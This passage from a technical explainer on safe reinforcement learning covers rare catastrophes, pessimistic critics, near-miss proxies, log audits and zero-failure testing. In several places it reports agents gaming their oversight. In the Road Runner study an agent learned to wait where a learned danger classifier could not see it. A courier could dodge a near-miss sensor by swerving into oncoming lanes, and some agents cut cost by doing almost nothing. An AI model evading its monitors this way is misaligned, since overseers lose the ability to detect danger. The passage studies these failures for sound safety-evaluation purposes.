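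Liu and Feng add that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment. Most importance-sampling tests of self-driving cars therefore cover only short scenes with a few other road users. Errors in the simulated behaviour of those road users also matter, because an absolute error of one in a million is large for an event that happens once in a million trips.

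### Replaying past accidents

An agent can replay stored accidents even if there is no way to create new ones. Accidents are easiest to collect early in training, before the agent has learned to avoid them. In the Pong experiment, the agent at first attempted one catastrophe in every 166 observations, and a person needed about four hours to label 120 of them. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted about one in every 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues estimate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days.

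In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) store a simulated four-legged robot's safe and unsafe experience separately. Every training batch for their safety critic takes a fixed share from each store, so the critic keeps training on old falls after the robot has nearly stopped falling. The critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright for a set number of steps, so a single fall provides many unsafe examples, and those furthest from the fall count for less. Longer horizons give earlier warnings but make the critic harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

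A fixed share of accidents in the training examples distorts the probabilities that a critic learns. Suppose the courier's accident rate is at its limit of 0.001 and half of the critic's training examples are trips with accidents. Without a correction, the critic predicts a 91% chance of an accident on the fast route instead of 1%. That may be good enough for comparing routes, but the program can't compare it with the limit. Weighting the examples by their true frequency restores the right scale, but each old accident then has little effect on training again. EVO, the method of Gao, Zhou and colleagues that fits a distribution to the tail of the costs, also replays extreme samples more often.

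Failures from earlier in training may not cover the ways the current agent fails. Uesato and colleagues tested this by restarting their agents from every condition that had caused a failure in training. One of the five humanoids never fell in these restarts, although it still fell from other starting postures.

Keeping only recent accidents avoids out-of-date examples but leaves very few examples to learn from. Gao, Ding and colleagues store the unsafe states that the previous policy visited and add a cost when the agent comes close to one of them. They report far fewer violations with similar rewards on their benchmark tasks. At the courier's accident rate and 20 trips per batch, this memory would be empty after 98% of batches.

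To avoid too much caution, the method also reduces the extra cost when the critic's estimate is higher than the cost observed in sampled episodes. After a batch without accidents, the observed cost is zero, so even a correct estimate looks too high. When accidents are rare, this correction would therefore tend to remove the caution that the memory was meant to add.

### Pessimistic cost critics

A critic can be trained to treat unfamiliar actions as dangerous without waiting for accidents. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Training fits the critic to the recorded outcomes while raising its risk estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowering them for actions already in the data. The estimates therefore rise most for actions that the policy favours but has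 rarely tried.

Before each step, the agent samples an action and rejects it if the estimated risk is above

(1 − γ)(χ − average failures per episode in the previous round)

where χ is the permitted failure probability per episode and γ the discount factor. After up to 100 attempts, the agent takes the least risky action it has found. A Lagrange multiplier also uses the critic's estimates to train the policy.

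Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including one in which a robot arm pushed a block without toppling it. They report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures during training than with earlier methods, and similar or better rewards. Failures still occurred when χ was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The agent also starts without any examples of failure, so it has to fail a few times before it can learn to recognize it.

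The main experiments allowed a failure probability of 0.03, 30 times the courier's limit. With χ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the threshold after a round without accidents would be 0.00001, so the critic would have to distinguish very small risks. One accident in a round of 20 trips would make the threshold negative. Every action would then fail the test, and the courier would take the one with the lowest estimated risk until the next round. This would work as an emergency brake, but it would respond to single accidents instead of the long-run rate.

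The pessimism also weakens on familiar routes. If the courier takes the fast route on 10% of trips, and 10% of the recorded trips used it, the two adjustments to the estimated risk cancel. The critic's estimate then depends on recorded accidents, and there may be none. Ju and colleagues combine an ensemble of critics, giving more weight to the most pessimistic ones, but this has a similar weakness. If every critic was trained on the same thousand safe trips, they may all rate the route as safe.

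### Near misses as a substitute for accidents

The designer can also count events that often precede an accident. In a Michigan Engineering (2026) news article on near-miss driving data, Liu says that near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated tests. The article reports that training on both near misses and crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at a test track.

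Another reason to include near misses, according to Liu and Feng, is that they can show the agent manoeuvres that prevented a crash. An agent trained only on crashes sees what to avoid but gets no examples of successful evasion.

Suppose the courier has 50 near misses for every accident. At the limit of 0.001 accidents per trip, it has 0.05 near misses per trip, so the designer would make that the near-miss limit. A batch of 20 trips then contains one near miss on average, and the noise in the constraint gradient falls from seven times the signal to about the same size. But if there are only 10 near misses per accident, the near-miss limit allows 0.005 accidents per trip, five times too many. Checking the ratio requires data on actual accidents, which the designer lacks.

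Like a monitor's detection rate, this ratio can change as the agent learns. If a sensor records a near miss whenever the courier passes within half a metre of an obstacle, the courier can learn to keep its distance by swinging into the oncoming lane. Near misses then become rarer, but head-on collisions become more likely.

*Trial without Error* describes an agent that got past a learned danger detector. In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. Saunders and colleagues' first classifier blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier didn't detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Correcting labelling mistakes and retraining the classifier reduced the average death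 rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero.

Some methods give the learner more information without changing what the cost limit means. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads the cost of a violation over the earlier steps of the same episode. If each episode's total cost stays the same, the same policies remain feasible and the best policy doesn't change. This helps a critic identify the decisions that led to an accident, but it doesn't solve the problem of rarity, because an episode without an accident still has a total cost of zero.

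*ScenePilot* (2026) trains a network to predict the risk of collision, using generated traffic with many near misses because collisions are too rare in normal traffic. It adds a training signal based on how the distance to other vehicles changes from one step to the next. In principle, the signal's contributions cancel over an episode, whereas penalties for every near miss would accumulate. But *ScenePilot* clips the network's targets to between 0 and 1, so the cancellation is no longer guaranteed.

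A near-miss cost also does not account for accidents that come without warning. Suppose the courier finds a route over an unguarded railway crossing that earns 10, never produces a near miss and ends in an accident with probability 0.01. Under the near-miss limit alone, the courier would always take it. The designer can add the original limit of 0.001 on accidents as a second constraint, which rules out always taking the crossing. At an accident rate of 0.001, though, 98% of batches of 20 trips contain no accident, so the courier learns about the crossing as slowly as it first learned about the fast route.

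## Checking that a severe outcome still counts after training

A training run can end with no recent accidents because the courier learned to avoid the fast route, or because the last few batches happened to contain none. A reviewer can look for the cause in the training logs, rerun training with changed settings, and test the finished courier.

### What to look for in the logs

The reviewer can start with λ. If the program has an upper bound on λ, the important figure is the share of updates in which λ was at the bound while the accident rate was above the limit. With the earlier bound of 100, λ would be flat at 100 in the courier's log, which looks like convergence, and the accident rate would be 0.01. If λ is at its bound while the accident rate is below the limit, that isn't a sign that the bound is too low, and the bound may have prevented windup.

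If λ was still rising when training stopped, the run may have been too short, or the limit may be impossible for any policy to meet. The trend is hard to see when accidents are rare. Suppose the courier's accident rate is stuck at 0.002, η is 1,000 and each batch has 30 trips. Over 100 updates, λ should rise by 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 80. Over 1,000 updates, the expected rise is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 260, so the reviewer needs a log covering at least 1,000 updates.

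The third figure is the strength of the cost's influence compared with the reward's:

λ‖∇J_C‖ / ‖∇J_R‖

When the limit is binding and training has settled, the two gradients should cancel, so this ratio should be close to 1. For the courier it is 200 × 0.01/2 = 1, but with λ stuck at 100 it is 0.5. Random errors make each batch's gradient longer but partly cancel over many batches, so the reviewer should average the gradients before measuring their lengths.

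The reviewer also has to use the gradients that changed the policy. In the earlier example with 15 trips on each route and a maximum update length of 4, the ratio at λ = 200 is 1 before the program shortens any updates. It falls to about 0.36 if the reviewer shortens the reward and cost parts of each update by the factor the program used for that update.

The reviewer should count the severe accidents that the cost estimate is based on. Three accidents in 3,000 trips give an estimated rate of 0.001, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0002 to 0.0029. An accident that the program replayed 50 times still counts as one. The reviewer should count scrapes separately, because an average based on hundreds of scrapes may include no severe accidents.

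The cost curve in a standard log can't replace this count. OmniSafe reports training cost as the mean over the last 100 completed episodes, according to *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). For a courier that always takes the fast route, that mean would be zero in 37% of readings.

### Rerunning with different numbers

A high λ in the logs does not prove that a severe accident had the intended effect. To test whether it did, the reviewer can change a number whose correct effect is known in advance and retrain. The table gives the share of fast trips that the courier should settle on after enough training, and the results of three faults.

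| Change | Correct result | λ capped at 100 | Recorded cost clipped at 1 | Reward and cost standardized together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| All rewards × 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| All rewards × 10 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Accident recorded as 10, limit still 0.001 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Accident recorded as 10, limit raised to 0.01 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
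| Upper bound on λ × 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Limit raised to 0.005 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Multiplying all rewards by 0.1 or 10 doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes λ* to 20 or 2,000. Stooke and colleagues used the same test to check their gradient rescaling. If the courier is careful at 0.1 and reckless at 10, λ can't get high enough at the larger scale, either because it has reached a bound or because it rises too slowly. The reviewer can tell which from the log, where λ is flat in the first case and still climbing in the second. Getting the same result at all three scales is reassuring only if every run meets the limit, because when the program standardizes reward and cost together, the courier takes the fast route at every scale.

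Recording each accident as 10 while leaving the limit at 0.001 reduces the permitted accident rate to 0.0001, so the courier should take the fast route on only 1% of trips. If its behaviour doesn't change, the larger number was probably lost before it could affect the policy. The program might clip costs, or a categorical critic's range might end below 10. It's also possible that the original limit wasn't binding, which the reviewer can check by comparing the original accident rate with the limit.

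If the limit rises by the same factor as the cost, the permitted accident rate stays the same and so should the courier's behaviour. Any change in behaviour means that some setting depends on the unit of cost. If the courier becomes safer, λ's upper bound or learning rate was probably keeping λ from reaching λ*, which has now fallen from 200 to 20. If it becomes less safe, the program is probably clipping the cost, so the limit rose but the recorded cost did not. If the same signal also includes scrapes, the reviewer also has to multiply their cost by 10, or the higher limit would permit more of them.

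Raising the bound on λ is worth the computing time only if λ reached the old bound. If the accident rate then falls to the limit, the old bound was too low. If λ rises to the new bound and nothing else changes, either no policy can meet the limit or something later in the program cancels the penalty. Training a second policy on cost alone helps to distinguish these two explanations.

The last test is to train with several limits. As the limit rises from 0.0005 to 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, the courier's share of fast trips should rise from 5% to 10%, 20% and 50%. From 0.01 upwards, the limit no longer matters. If the accident rate is the same at every limit, the constraint does not influence the policy over that range.

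If there are several costs, the reviewer should also change them one at a time and watch the weights on the others. Girgis and colleagues showed that when a program adds up the rewards and penalties before normalizing them, changing one multiplier also changes the relative contribution of the other terms. If the designer left the penalty in the reward, the equivalent test is to multiply M by different factors. If the agent behaves the same at every M, the penalty may not be affecting what it learns. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on camera images, ran this kind of test with cost weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 and found that the balance of reward and cost was highly sensitive to the weight.

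For the courier, the share of fast trips takes far fewer trips to measure than the accident rate. In 1,000 trips, a 10% share gives about 100 fast trips and 1 expected accident, while a 1% share gives about 10 fast trips and 0.1 expected accidents. A real agent may not have two clearly labelled routes, so the reviewer has to find a frequent behaviour known to lead to accidents, such as speeding at junctions.

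Every setting, including the unchanged one, also needs several runs with different random seeds. Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of simulated driving agents with effectively identical settings. They called an episode catastrophic if its cost was more than four times the limit. The share of catastrophic episodes differed between the two sets by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 percentage points at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the difference was 11.5 points on the four seeds that both sets shared, almost as large as the 12.2-point improvement they measured for their own method. A reviewer who reran each setting once could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of the change.

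### 2,480 runs across tasks and limits

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a verdict can depend on the chosen limit. The study expanded in March 2026 from four Safety-Gymnasium tasks to eight. In four, a point robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four, a walking or running robot must obey a speed limit.

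They first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and plotted average reward against average cost for each task. From each curve they read off λ*, the multiplier at which the cost met the chosen limit. They then compared three methods at two limits per task: λ fixed at λ*, the ordinary gradient update, and a PID update. They used 10 seeds throughout, for a total of 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, which took about 57,000 processor-core hours.

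No method was best throughout. On the point robot's goal task, PointGoal1, with a limit of 10, the gradient update had an average cost of 9.06 and a return of 6.62, while the PID update had a cost of 27.47 and a return of 22.34. With a limit of 25, all three methods had average costs above the limit, so a method that meets a strict limit doesn't necessarily meet a looser one. On the four speed tasks, each run with limits of 25 and 400, one method had the highest return among those that met the limit in four of the eight cases, another in three and the third in one.

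The curves help to explain why. On one task, reward fell steeply when the cost limit dropped below about 20, but raising the limit above that added little reward. On another, the curve had a fairly constant slope. On a third, it was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300 and steep again beyond that. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several limits, on both steep and flat parts of the curve. For PointGoal1, they suggest limits of 15 and 40.

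Averages over ten seeds also hid failures. For the one-legged hopper with a limit of 25, one method had an average cost of 24.54 with a standard deviation of 6.23. Spoor and colleagues point out that a method can appear to meet the limit on average while individual runs violate it. A designer deploys the policy from one run, so the reviewer has to check that policy.

Even the fixed λ* was unreliable. On the circle task, agents trained at λ* had an average cost of 4.75, far below the limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to having smoothed the curves from which they read λ*. The earlier version of their study found that automatic updates matched or beat a fixed multiplier on all four of its tasks, apparently because the updates led to very different learning paths.

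The study provides little evidence about PID control in general because it tested only one setting. The proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001, and the derivative gain was zero. The final excess on PointGoal1 was 27.47 − 10 = 17.47, at which the proportional term adds only 0.0017 to λ, too little to have much damping effect. Stooke and colleagues damped oscillations with a proportional gain of 1, although gains aren't directly comparable between programs that scale costs differently.

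The integral term was also slow. If the program updated λ once per epoch of 20,000 steps, each run had 1,750 updates, and a constant excess of 17.47 would add about 3.1 to λ over the run. Starting from 1, λ would end at about 4.1, below the λ* of 4.67 that the fixed multipliers gave for this limit. This is only a rough check because the excess probably varied during training, but it suggests that the PID agents may have violated the limit because λ rose too slowly. With a learning rate of 0.035, the gradient update could have raised λ from 1 to 4.67 in about 100 updates. The program capped the PID multiplier at 100, which is too high to explain the violation.

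*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, especially when a network sets a separate multiplier for each state. This suggests testing more than one setting.

A reviewer can't read the balance of reward and cost from the logged λ alone, even when training uses Stooke and colleagues' rescaling factor β. Spoor and colleagues used β in all their runs. With exact gradients, it should make λ* equal to 1 for any binding limit, but λ* ranged from 0.07 for the hopper with a limit of 400 to 7.95 for the button task with a limit of 10. This is probably because β compares the lengths of the noisy reward and cost gradients, and noise doesn't lengthen both equally.

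### Why benchmark averages say little about catastrophes

Suppose an agent meets a benchmark's cost limit of 25 with an average cost of 24.54, of which 0.001 comes from severe accidents that cost 1 each. If these accidents became ten times as common, the average would rise to 24.549, and no one would notice because costs vary by several units between runs. The benchmark was not designed to reveal such a change, since it gives a severe accident no more weight than one step in a hazard.

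An average can hide a few episodes with very high costs, as it did for CPO on PointGoal1. Tetteh and Fleming found a more extreme case in a task where a robot pushes a box. One method's cost averaged 20 across all episodes but 204 in the worst 10%, so nearly all the cost came from those episodes.

An agent can also achieve a low average by doing very little. In the hardest of Tetteh and Fleming's driving tasks, their method reduced the share of catastrophic episodes from 31.6% to 19.4%, but 28.6% of its episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary Lagrangian method. In a racing task, no agent completed a single stage of the course, and lower costs were largely due to agents driving shorter distances. A reviewer should therefore report accidents per completed delivery as well as accidents per trip, because a courier that stays at the depot has no accidents.

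Reporting the worst episodes helps, but the figures often depend on very few episodes. *BCPPO* (2026) replaces Safety-Gymnasium's usual costs with a small cost for each action and an occasional spike, so a policy can keep its average cost within the limit and still have a large tail. This setup is closer to the courier's problem. But the paper tests each policy on only 20 episodes, so the average of the worst 5% is the cost of a single episode.

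### How many accident-free trips are enough

The finished courier still needs a test of its own. If its accident rate is p and trips are independent, the probability of n trips without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001, the reviewer needs enough trips that a courier with a rate of 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995

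*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same number for software that reads documents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing harms in medical research, gives a shortcut called the *rule of three*: after n trials without an event, the upper limit for its probability is about 3/n. The number of trials needed can depend heavily on the formula. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the fact that accidents are rare. A one-sided version of this bound would require about 1.5 million trips to support the same claim.

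For an accident rate of one in a million, the exact formula requires about 3 million trips. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) estimates that human drivers cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. Showing that a self-driving car does better would take about 750 million kilometres without a fatality.

A courier trained to have accidents at exactly the limit of 0.001 per trip will usually fail the test, because it has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trips without one. To have an 80% chance, its true rate must be about 0.00007, a thirteenth of the limit. The designer therefore has to train with a stricter limit than the one the reviewer will check, or run a longer test that allows some accidents. With one accident allowed, the test needs about 4,750 trips.

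The reviewer has to choose the number of trips and permitted accidents before the test. If the designer submits 20 saved versions of a courier, each with a true rate of 0.001, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the 5% error probability among the 20 versions keeps that chance to about 5%, but each version then needs about 6,000 trips. A designer who adjusts the courier after a failed test also has to use new trips for the next test.

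The result applies to deployment only if the test trips resemble the real ones. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the usual simplifying assumption that every run has the same probability of failure. Suppose accidents happen only on icy mornings, as in the earlier example. A courier that always takes the fast route would pass any number of summer trips, even though its accident rate over the year is 0.01. Thousands of trips on the same few mornings are also not independent. The same concern applies to simulators. Tetteh and Fleming's driving tests drew their scenarios from the training pool, so they don't show how the agents would do in new ones.

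The monitor must also record every accident. If it records only one in ten, the reviewer needs about 30,000 trips without a recorded accident to support the same claim. Adversarial search can find dangerous conditions much faster than ordinary trips can, but a search that finds none doesn't by itself give an accident rate.

The courier also has to choose its actions in the test the same way it will in service. Both of Tetteh and Fleming's studies tested each policy without its usual randomness. A courier that takes the fast route on 40% of trips would always choose the careful route in such a test, because that is its more probable action. It would complete all 2,995 trips without an accident and then, in service, have four times as many accidents as the designer allows. If the courier keeps learning or adjusting λ in service, the result applies only to the version the reviewer tested.
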